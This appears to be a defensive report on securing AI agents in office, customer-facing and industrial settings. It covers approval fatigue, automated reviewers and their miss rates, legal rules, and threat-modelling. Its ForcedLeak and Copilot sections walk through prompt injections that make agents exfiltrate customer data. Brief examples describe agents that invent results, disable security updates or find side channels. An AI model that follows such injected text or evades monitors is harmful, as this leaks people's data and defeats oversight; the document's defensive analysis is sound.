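According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core weakness. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and reaches a similar conclusion. In its example, referring 500 actions a day produces a worse outcome than referring five. No people took part, so the result depends on the model's assumptions about fatigue.

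Suppose only ten of the employee's 200 daily requests concern irreversible actions, and all the harmful requests are among them. If the employee reviews only those ten, a harmful request still appears about every 20 working days, but it is now one in 200 requests instead of one in 4,000. At 38.6 seconds each, the ten requests take about six minutes a day, so the employee has time to read them properly.

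Human approval works only if someone has sorted the agent's actions correctly. ASD's ACSC recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. It suggests checkpoints for system resets, outgoing network traffic and deleting critical records. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their consequences, and it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. A company can use such a model to suggest categories, but a person should check the dangerous ones.

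### Showing the effect

An agent's own explanation is a poor basis for approval, because an attacker may have influenced it. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. Hossain and colleagues tested how much such information helps. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request itself doesn't reveal the problem.

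Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, with 20 people using each of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and the full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
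| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers clearly approved fewer harmful requests when they had more information, but the benefit of rearranging that information is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by about eight percentage points compared with the full history, with a margin of error from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase. The last screen gave no advantage in cases that depended on a link across several steps, where reviewers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

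Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than an employee who sees one harmful request in 4,000. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. A better screen is worth having in every setting, but it cannot be the only protection against a serious loss.

### A second reviewer

Adding another tired reviewer helps little. If two people each independently caught 13.6% of harmful requests, together they would still miss about 75%. In practice they might do worse, because each may assume the other has checked.

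A second reviewer is more useful if they have different information or a different responsibility from the first. For example, a budget holder knows whether the company wants a contract, and a finance officer can check whether the bank details belong to the supplier. A second review takes too much staff time to do 200 times a day, but it is reasonable for a few large payments or for changes to a dangerous process.

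### Automated review

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer in Claude Code blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not fall during long sessions. According to Anthropic, fixed rules allow actions such as reading files and editing files within the project. A model quickly checks the remaining actions and tends to block uncertain ones. Any action it blocks then gets a slower check, which uses reasoning to make the final decision.

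In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, the 4,000 requests in the example above would produce about 16 mistaken blocks for each harmful request. If the system sent every blocked request to a person, they would see about 17 requests a month rather than 4,000. Claude Code usually tells the agent to find a safer way instead, and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

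Because the reviewer is also a language model, whatever misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer. Anthropic tries to prevent this by giving the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. An instruction in a malicious web page therefore cannot reach the reviewer directly. But this also hides where the data came from. In the auditor example, the reviewer might well let the file through because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

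Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the rate of harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

Automated reviewers can also be wrong about what the user wanted. In a test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

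*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate, partly because the reviewer never checks edits to project files. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a news summary of the test, gives the rate as 81% across 128 scenarios. This is compatible with the 89% success rate in Anthropic's experiment, which used clearly dangerous commands, but it shows that the reviewer is much weaker when the limits of a task are unclear, as is common in office work.

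In Anthropic's experiment, using human approval alongside the automated reviewer would have raised the number of dangerous commands blocked only from 937 to 943 out of 1,053, because the testers refused just six of the 116 that the reviewer allowed. But the testers saw every prompt, and a person who saw only a few serious requests might catch more. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. ASD's ACSC suggests having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and adding a person's approval for high-stakes ones.

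### Delay with undo

A company can also let an action go ahead but keep it reversible for a while. The mail system could hold an assistant's outgoing messages for ten minutes, and deleted files could stay in a recycle bin for 30 days. The employee then only has to notice the harmful action, rather than approve every harmless one. The agent must not have permission to empty the bin or shorten the delay, or an attacker could use the agent to remove the protection.

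The company can delay a change to the email address on a customer's account and notify the old address, much like the waiting period for account recovery.

Being able to undo an agent's actions does not help with leaked documents or physical damage in a plant. Delaying an action for ten minutes so that someone can object can also be dangerous in a plant, because a pump may need to stop immediately.

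### Limits that need no approval

If a company can state in advance what an agent must never do, it can usually enforce the rule without asking a person to approve each action. Limits such as the £50 refund cap suit customer-facing agents especially well, because these agents handle many requests and the person confirming an action may be the attacker. Such limits are just as important in a plant, where harm can happen faster than a person can respond.

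Limits take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that an isolated environment needs new settings for each new ability, and that access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A company also cannot use a fixed rule to decide whether an unusual contract is a good idea. A staff assistant will keep facing decisions like that, so it needs human approval more than the other agents do, and the company should save its employees' attention for those decisions.

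## Which laws, standards and official guidance apply to each setting?

Most of the rules an AI agent must meet concern what it handles, such as personal data, card numbers or machinery, so moving the same model from an office to a shop or a plant changes which rules apply.

A law applies whether or not a company agrees to it, but a technical standard is binding only if a law or contract requires it. Official guidance is voluntary, but it can matter after an incident. EU data protection law, for example, requires "appropriate" security, and a regulator deciding what was appropriate may look at what government security agencies had recommended.

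| Rule | Main setting | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Internal and customer-facing | EU law | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act: disclosing that a person is talking to AI | Customer-facing | EU law | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: AI used to manage workers | Internal | EU law | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: safety components of critical infrastructure | Industrial | EU law | From 2 December 2027 |
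| PCI DSS, the payment-card standard | Customer-facing | Contract | In force |
| NIS2, on cybersecurity | Industrial | National laws under an EU directive | Due by October 2024, but several countries were late |
| Machinery Regulation | Industrial | EU law | From 20 January 2027, with AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| NERC CIP, for the North American power grid | Industrial | Standards made binding by regulators | In force |
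| IEC 62443, for industrial control systems | Industrial | Voluntary, unless a contract or regulator requires it | Published |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | All | Voluntary | Published May 2026 |
| NIST's control overlays for agents | All | Voluntary for most companies | No draft yet |

### Internal agents: personal data and confidentiality

The GDPR applies whenever an agent processes information about identifiable people, which an assistant that reads mail does constantly. The company needs a lawful purpose and may use only the data that purpose requires, so leaving HR folders out of the assistant's index is a legal matter as well as good security. If the assistant reveals a forgotten salary spreadsheet, the company may have to report a data breach within 72 hours, even if nobody attacked the system.

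People can also ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion, so the company must be able to find and delete a person's data in the agent's memory. If a vendor runs the agent, the contract must require the vendor to process the data only on the company's instructions.

Confidentiality duties can require barriers inside a company. A law firm that advises two rival bidders must keep each bidder's files from the staff advising the other. An assistant with one index of all the firm's files could reveal one bidder's information to the other's team, so the firm needs separate indexes. EU law protects trade secrets only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. Giving a secret formula to an assistant whose vendor may train on it could weaken that protection.

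### Internal agents: managing workers

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products or because it has a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as making employment decisions. The employment category covers hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring performance, and assigning tasks according to a worker's behaviour or traits.

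An assistant that ranks sales staff by reading their mail is probably on the Act's high-risk list, but one that looks up the holiday policy is not. The Act exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision, but the Commission's draft guidelines leave little room for this exception, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as merely preparatory, and one that profiles people cannot use the exception. The sales assistant would therefore still be high-risk if a manager had to approve its ranking.

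The provider of a high-risk system must build in automatic logging and a way for a person to oversee and override the system. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For employment systems, the provider does this itself, without an outside body. The employer must tell workers about the system before using it, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

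These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready. The guidelines may also change. The consultation on them was due to close on 23 June 2026, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), and the final version should come before the duties start. Even then, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state.

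A company can unintentionally take on the provider's duties under the Act, because they apply to any organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This can happen when a company buys an assistant for searching documents and a manager starts using it to score the team. A policy against such use helps, but blocking the assistant's access to performance records is more dependable.

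One ban already applies. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Customer-facing agents: disclosure and consumer law

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* notes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty covers agents but not simple rule-based replies, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. A shop that builds an agent on another company's model and runs it under its own name is probably the provider, so it can't leave this duty to the model's developer.

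Ordinary software should display the notice in the chat window or play it at the start of a call. If the notice depends on an instruction to the model, a user could get the model to claim to be human. Disclosure does not stop attacks, so a company that has met this duty may still have an insecure agent.

Consumer law applies to what the agent tells customers. In the EU, a misleading statement can be an unfair commercial practice whether an employee or a program made it. The Air Canada ruling held the airline liable for its chatbot's answer on different legal grounds. This is another reason for the agent to take prices and contract terms from approved records.

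EU rules that took effect in June 2026 also require many online sellers to provide a clearly labelled function for withdrawing from a contract. An agent may help customers use this function, but should not be able to hide it or talk them out of using it. Customers buying financial services at a distance can ask to deal with a person if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool, so a bank's agent needs a reliable way to transfer them to staff. A similar transfer would also have helped the locked-out Instagram users.

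### Customer-facing agents: card payments

Card companies require businesses that accept cards to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), usually through a contract with the business's bank. The standard covers systems that store, process or transmit card data, and systems that could affect the security of that data.

If a customer types a card number into the chat, the chat software, the saved transcript and the model vendor's servers may all fall under the standard. The shop would then have to secure and document all of them. It is much easier to take payments on a separate page and give the agent only a reference to the payment, as in the refund design described earlier.

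Some customers will type their card details into the chat, so software should mask them before they reach the model or the transcript. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, forbids a shop from keeping the card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment, even in encrypted form. It also requires the shop to keep audit logs for 12 months.

### Customer-facing agents: automated decisions

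Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan probably qualifies, and closing an account that someone uses to earn a living might, but refusing a £40 refund probably does not.

A company can automate such a decision if a contract with the customer requires it, a law authorises it or the customer has explicitly agreed. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer ask for a person's review, give their side and contest the result. The agent therefore needs a way to pass the case and the facts behind the decision to a human reviewer.

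A decision may still count as automated if a person only confirms the agent's recommendation. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The reviewer needs the authority and time to reach a different result. A company whose reviewers accept nearly every recommendation should be ready to show that they really considered each case.

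The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions, with safeguards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits such decisions in the EU.

### Industrial agents: the AI Act and machinery

Annex III includes AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. AI on a factory's packaging line is outside this category, though the rules on machinery may cover it.

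Whether the pump-maintenance agent falls in this category depends on what "safety component" means. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system can qualify either because it is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or because its failure would endanger people or property, even if safety was never its purpose.

The July 2026 amendment narrowed the first route. Its preamble excludes systems that only assist users, improve performance or automate work. But the definition still includes the second route. A water company's agent that schedules routine pump repairs from exported data is probably outside the category. If the company cancels its inspections and relies on the agent to warn of a dangerous failure, there is a serious possibility that the agent falls into the category by the second route. Keeping independent alarms and trips therefore protects the plant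 and strengthens the argument that the agent is not a safety component.

If the agent falls into the category, the provider must supply logs, human oversight and protection against attack, and assess the system's conformity itself. These duties start on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear how this exemption will work for agents, because vendors may replace the underlying model several times a year.

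On 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive. Manufacturers must protect safety-related software and data from corruption and ensure that connecting another device does not create a hazard. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause danger and log interventions in the safety software. If a safety function relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, an outside body must assess it. A manufacturer would therefore find it much simpler to let an agent suggest production schedules than to give it any part in an emergency stop.

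The European Union also changed the AI Act so that its high-risk requirements do not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers designing machines now do not yet have the exact text.

### Industrial agents: NIS2 and the power grid

NIS2 covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and transport, and in parts of manufacturing. It applies to an organisation's IT as well as its industrial equipment, so it covers a water company's AI assistant for staff. The required security measures include access control, backups and checks on suppliers. Managers must approve these measures and can be liable for failures.

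After a significant incident, the organisation has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notice and a month to send a final report. It therefore needs logs that quickly show what the agent did and who or what prompted it. It also depends on its vendors to disclose problems. Microsoft fixed several Copilot flaws before announcing them, so contracts should require vendors to tell customers promptly about incidents that affect them.

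The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the critical infrastructure protection (NERC CIP) standards for the power grid. Regulators make them binding in the US and much of Canada, with large fines for violations. For its more important control systems, a utility must define an electronic perimeter, send outside connections through controlled access points and allow only traffic that it has a documented reason to allow. It must also authorise changes to the systems' configuration. An agent that works on exported data outside the perimeter fits these rules well, but one that could change a relay's settings itself would be difficult to reconcile with them.

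The standards require people who connect remotely to go through an intermediate computer and use multi-factor authentication. These requirements cover access by a person and exclude routine communication between systems, so it is unclear whether they apply to an agent that decides for itself when to open a session. Until this is clarified, a utility would be wise to apply the stricter rule and have a named person authorise each session.

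### The full position of the May 2026 guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by ASD's ACSC and its partners, covers every setting and is stricter than most of the law. It divides the risks into five classes.

| Risk class | What can go wrong | Examples of recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | Its own identity, minimal rights and short-lived credentials |
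| Design and configuration | Nobody reviews a third-party component, or permissions go out of date | Checks on every request and barriers between agents |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts | Explicit prohibitions and tests for harmful shortcuts |
| Structural | A fault or attack spreads through connected agents and tools | Isolation, limits on resources and approved tools |
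| Accountability | Nobody can tell which of several agents caused a wrong payment | Combined logs and a named owner for the risk |

The classes overlap. In the guidance's example of a structural failure, a small flaw makes several agents keep replanning and passing unclear tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread to another agent and expose sensitive data. Giving each agent narrow permissions would limit the damage, but investigators would still struggle to find the cause if each agent kept its own log.

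The agencies recommend starting with a low-risk task and a small set of permitted actions, then giving the agent more access or independence in stages. The organisation should use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to reverse a step. In uncertain cases, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions first, including abolishing a low-value process instead of automating it.

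Their overall advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, this excludes a support agent that handles home addresses and a maintenance agent that holds a plant's network diagrams. Until security practices and standards mature, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

The document is not entirely consistent on this point. It also recommends fresh credentials for high-impact actions and a person's approval for high-stakes ones, which an agent limited to low-risk work would never take. It probably means that low-risk use is the default, and that organisations that go further should apply these controls as a minimum.

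Many vendors already encourage organizations to go further than the agencies advise. Microsoft connects Copilot to employees' mail and files. OpenAI's guide for security managers explains how to control agents that handle invoices and customers' records, and Schneider Electric and its partners are developing industrial agents that can start corrective actions. These companies treat sensitive work as acceptable if the controls are good enough, but the agencies doubt that anyone can yet show that the controls meet that standard.

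Both sides have incentives that could distort their advice. Vendors earn money from wider use, while security agencies deal with the incidents but gain little when an agent saves a company time. The Copilot flaws support the agencies' caution about sensitive data, although a strict ban may push staff towards unapproved tools. A company that goes beyond the agencies' advice should record which limits make the task acceptable, who accepted the remaining risk and what would make it withdraw the agent.

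### NIST's control overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls with supplementary guidance. An overlay for agents could turn advice such as "use least privilege" into a list of controls that an auditor can check.

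NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026. As of 20 October 2026, its project page listed no draft of either agent overlay. Older documents have a different title because NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, following an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

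The overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. That suits a staff assistant or a support agent, but a plant would need separate rules for functional safety, because an agent can keep its data secure and still recommend running a pump until it fails.

### Where the rules fall short

Suitable standards are scarcest for industrial agents. CISA notes that international AI standards are "broadly aligned" to using AI in IT environments. It refers plant owners to three documents from the European standards body ETSI, on AI security and the data supply chain, but tells them to check how far such standards apply to their equipment. IEC 62443, by contrast, was designed for control systems, but not for software that might follow instructions in a maintenance note.

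Rules written for people do not always fit agents. A utility can train an engineer and run a background check before granting access, but neither step has a clear equivalent for a model. ASD's ACSC recommends writing down who is legally accountable for an agent. That settles responsibility inside the company, but not how a court would divide the blame among the company, the agent's vendor and the model's developer.

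The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and providers must show that their systems do. This is hard to test. ASD's ACSC warns that many current tests are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, so gaps in them can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. An assessor can more easily verify that a credential opens only one folder, that the refund software blocks a £500 refund, or that data can flow out of the plant but not into it.

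## What happens when one agent belongs to two settings?

A company may deploy an agent for its own sales staff but let strangers write to it through a web form. An office agent can affect a plant if technicians carry out the work orders it writes. An equipment maker's support agent may chat with customers and also have remote access to their machines. If a security team looks only at where such an agent is deployed, it will overlook some of the attackers or possible harm.

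### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that another Salesforce feature, Web-to-Lead, puts a form on a public website so that people such as conference visitors can leave their details. An employee may later ask an agent to go through these enquiries.

In July 2025, the security company Noma reported a flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, that let a stranger use the form to steal customer data. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) describes the attack. The attacker wrote instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked the agent to process new enquiries, the agent followed both the employee's request and the hidden instructions. It searched the customer database and sent the results out through an image,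 much as in EchoLeak.

Salesforce had a list of approved web addresses to prevent this, but one domain on the list had expired. Anyone could buy it for as little as $5 and receive the data there. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the attack could have exposed customers' contact details, information about pending sales and internal communications.

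The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Noma sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from alarming findings, and the reports describe its demonstration rather than a theft from a real company. But Salesforce accepted the finding, took back the expired domain and released patches that stop agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. Companies also had to search their existing enquiries for suspicious instructions, because text an attacker submitted before the repair would still be in the database.

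The repair blocked one route for leaking data, but the model still could not reliably distinguish an enquiry from an instruction. In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reported another attack on Agentforce through a public enquiry form. This time the agent sent the data by email, which a list of trusted web addresses does not cover. Similarly, text in a SharePoint form could make Microsoft's Copilot send customer data to an attacker's email address. Capsule Security found both flaws, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), and Microsoft and Salesforce patched them.

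### A work order needs no network connection

One-way data transfer out of a plant prevents an office agent from sending commands to the controllers, but the agent can still influence the technicians. Suppose it writes a work order that specifies the wrong seal for a pump. A technician fits that seal, and the pump leaks three weeks later. No controller receives a command, so the plant's network monitoring has nothing to detect.

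An agent can also find an indirect route without an attacker's help. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of an agent that has no access to email but discovers it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A review that lists only the agent's network connections would miss both this route and work orders.

Technicians can refuse an order that looks wrong, and experienced ones sometimes will. But an order with the correct part number and a page reference to the manual looks like any other, so they have little reason to question it unless they have information the agent lacks.

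### A vendor's agent with access to equipment

Suppose a manufacturer of industrial cooling machines runs a support agent for 300 plants. When staff at a plant ask about an alarm, the agent connects to the machine, reads its data and can restart it or change its settings. The agent is customer-facing for the manufacturer, but for each plant it is an industrial agent that another company controls.

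An attacker could steal a login from the least secure of the 300 plants, or hide instructions in a fault log that someone uploads to the chat. If the agent uses one account for all customers' machines, the attacker could try to make it act on a machine at another plant. The Drift thefts affected hundreds of organisations through a single vendor's product. Cloudflare, one of the victims, suspects that the thieves were collecting credentials and customer information for later attacks. Credentials stolen from the cooling company, however, could give thieves immediate control of equipment.

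### From a complaint to a work order

An invented example shows how a message can pass through all three settings. A company bottles fizzy drinks. Its plant has a carbonator, a pressurised tank that dissolves carbon dioxide in the drink. The tank can safely hold 6 bar of pressure, and a relief valve opens at 5 bar to keep it from bursting.

A former contractor with a grudge opens the company's support chat and complains that some bottles from line 2 were flat. He adds that one of the company's engineers told him the relief valve opens too early and should be set to 7 bar. The support agent summarises this in a ticket: "Bottles from line 2 flat. Relief valve opens too early and should be set to 7 bar." Because the agent left out the source, the contractor's claim about what an engineer said is now a plain statement in the company's own records.

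An internal agent in the quality department reads the tickets every night and looks for patterns. The contractor has sent similar complaints from several accounts, so the problem appears widespread, and the agent asks for the valve to be adjusted. A maintenance agent turns the request into a work order, adds the part number and schedules the job for the next planned stop. A technician then resets the valve, and the tank can now burst before the valve opens.

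| Step | Authority used | Apparent source of the claim | Check that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The support agent writes a ticket | The company's account in the ticket system | The support agent | The ticket accepts only a product, a batch number and a defect from a fixed list |
| The quality agent requests maintenance | The quality department's right to request work | Several matching tickets | A complaint can lead to an inspection but not to a change of setting |
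| The maintenance agent issues an order | The maintenance planner's login | The planner | The maintenance system refuses to change a safety setting unless an engineer has approved that change |
| The technician resets the valve | The technician's access to the equipment | An official work order | The technician compares the order with the pressure limit marked on the tank |

The maintenance agent uses the planner's login, which makes the origin even harder to trace. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, described this problem to NIST. Its members reported that at some insurance companies, agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters, so the decisions appear in the logs as the adjusters' own.

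A filter for prompt injections would probably not stop the contractor's message, because it contains no instruction to a model, only a false claim that somebody might act on. An honest customer could cause the same accident by repeating a rumour about the valve.

The fixed list of defects would block the claim at the start, but it would discard useful details from genuine customers. The company could instead keep the customer's exact words and label them unverified, but that works only if all three agents preserve the label. CaMeL can track the source of data within one program, whereas these agents may come from three vendors. *Agent Security RFI*, another response to NIST, points out that networks of agents can span several operators and include agents outside the user's control.

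The maintenance system's check is the most dependable because it applies wherever the request came from. The engineer can compare the proposed pressure with the tank's design documents, which the contractor could not influence through the chat. The contractor might still get the plant to stop line 2 for an unnecessary inspection. To limit this risk, the planner could check the line's pressure records before stopping it.

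### What the US government asked

In its January 2026 request for information, NIST asked how threats to agents vary with several factors, including "internal vs. external deployment", and whether the same factors change how well security controls work. It asked separately about the people and systems an agent interacts with, such as people who are not its users, machinery and other agents. The question about interactions is more informative in the bottling example, where the main danger comes from what the agents pass to each other and finally to a technician.

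None of these three questions was on the shorter list that NIST asked respondents with little time to prioritise. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the answers. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that concern about these threats is holding back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. The summary's abstract contains no finding on whether internal and external agents need different protection.

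Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of creating a new one. Some respondents suggested how to decide which agents need more protection. Anthropic wrote that this depends on what an agent can reach and do, so a coding assistant confined to an isolated environment needs less than an agent that can change live systems. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that two industry coalitions recommended assessing how an agent's autonomy, tools and operating environment affect the possible harm.

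### Sorting by setting or by consequence

A company knows an agent's setting before designing it. If the public will use the agent, the company can expect repeated attacks from people who have not proved their identity. If the agent will work in a plant, the company can expect old equipment and must put safety first. The setting also shows which laws to check and which department to involve. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction and warns that agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats.

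Sorting agents by setting would misclassify the sales agent in ForcedLeak. Only employees could give it tasks, so a security team would probably call it internal and focus on employees' access rights. But anyone who visited the company's website could attack it.

OpenAI advises security managers to prioritise agents by their potential impact, based on their reach and the most serious effect they can complete. This assessment has the advantage of changing when the agent does. An internal agent is still internal after someone gives it a tool for paying suppliers, but its potential effect is much more serious. The Frontier Model Forum also supports this approach, noting that an injection may do little in a tightly isolated agent but could leak data or alter systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

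But agents with the same possible effects can face very different attackers. Suppose two agents can each send a password reset link for any customer's account. One takes requests from 20 trained support staff, and the other takes them from the public. Sorting by consequence puts them in the same class because their reach and maximum completed effect are the same, but the public agent needs much stronger identity checks and limits on repeated attempts. Neither of the two measures in OpenAI's guide captures this difference, though the guide also covers which untrusted inputs can influence an agent.

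The maximum completed effect can also be hard to determine. The bottling company's support team might decide that the worst its agent can do is write a misleading ticket. By OpenAI's definition, the team should follow the effect until somebody makes an independent decision, and in the example nobody does so before the technician resets the valve. But the team may not know that another agent reads its tickets.

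### A rule that uses both

The two approaches can be combined by planning for attacks from the least trusted source that can influence the agent and limiting its actions according to the most serious effect it can cause, regardless of where it is nominally deployed.

To find the least trusted source, a company has to trace the agent's inputs back through other agents and databases. It can stop where ordinary software reduces outside text to one of a fixed set of harmless options, such as a list of defects. It has to keep tracing past a summary written by another model, because an attacker's claim can survive in the summary.

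The company finds the most serious effect by following the agent's outputs forward until an independent decision or an enforced limit stops them. A person who approves an action decides independently only if they have more to go on than the agent's explanation, as the engineer with the tank's design documents does. If an agent can repeat an action, the company should count the total harm.

| Agent | Least trusted source | Most serious effect | What the rule requires |
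|---|---|---|---|
| Sales agent | Anyone who fills in the web form | Customer records leave the company | Protection against public attacks, access only to the enquiry it is handling, and control of every way out |
| Agent that writes maintenance orders | A customer whose complaint reaches it through other agents | A technician makes equipment dangerous | No trust in tickets by default, and an engineer's approval for any change that affects safety |
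| Vendor's support agent | Someone with a stolen customer login | A machine at another plant stops or runs unsafely | Separate credentials for each plant, and no remote changes without that plant's permission |

In ForcedLeak, the rule would have drawn attention to the web form and the outgoing data. It would not have revealed that a domain on Salesforce's list had expired, so someone would still have had to check the list. Narrower access would have helped even with the expired domain on the list, because an agent that could read only one enquiry could not have leaked the rest of the customer database.

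For the maintenance agent, the rule leads to the check that would have stopped the contractor. The rule also shows why one-way transfer is not enough, because the dangerous effect comes through the technician.

The rule is harder to apply to the cooling company's agent, because the vendor controls the agent but the plant suffers the harm. Each plant therefore has to enforce its own limit. It could let the agent read exported machine data but require a human engineer to connect through the plant's broker before anyone changes a setting. A plant that loses cooling at 3 am may have to wait for that engineer, when the agent might have restarted the machine in a minute. If a restart is safe, the plant could approve that one command in advance and have its own equipment check that conditions are suitable.

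### What the rule costs

Most office agents read something that an outsider wrote, so under the rule, most of them count as exposed to public attack. Those whose possible effects are small still need few limits. For example, if an assistant reads outside email but can only book meeting rooms, the worst likely result is a booked room that nobody uses. Agents that combine untrusted input with serious effects need many more limits, and they are often the agents that would save the most work.

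Suppose the bottling plant issues 40 work orders a day, and six of them would change a setting on the basis of text from outside the company. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each one, the checks take:

6 × 15 = 90 minutes a day

The plant could reduce this by letting engineers approve a safe range for routine settings in advance. It could also use two separate agents. One would read complaints and could request only inspections. The other would read only the plant's own records and propose adjustments, but it would miss anything useful that customers had noticed.

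Distrusting complaints can also delay a response to a real danger. If a customer reports glass in a bottle, the company should not wait for an engineer to confirm it before holding back the rest of the batch. The company could let the quality agent hold a batch immediately but allow only a person to release it. An attacker could then send false reports to keep good drinks off the shelves, so the company would need to limit how much stock the agent can hold and have someone review each hold quickly.

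Someone also has to keep the map of inputs and outputs up to date. The support team's assessment may be correct at launch but wrong a month later, when the quality department connects another agent to the ticket system. The company could require the ticket system's owner to approve every new system that reads the tickets and notify the support team. That would add paperwork to a connection that might otherwise take five minutes to set up.
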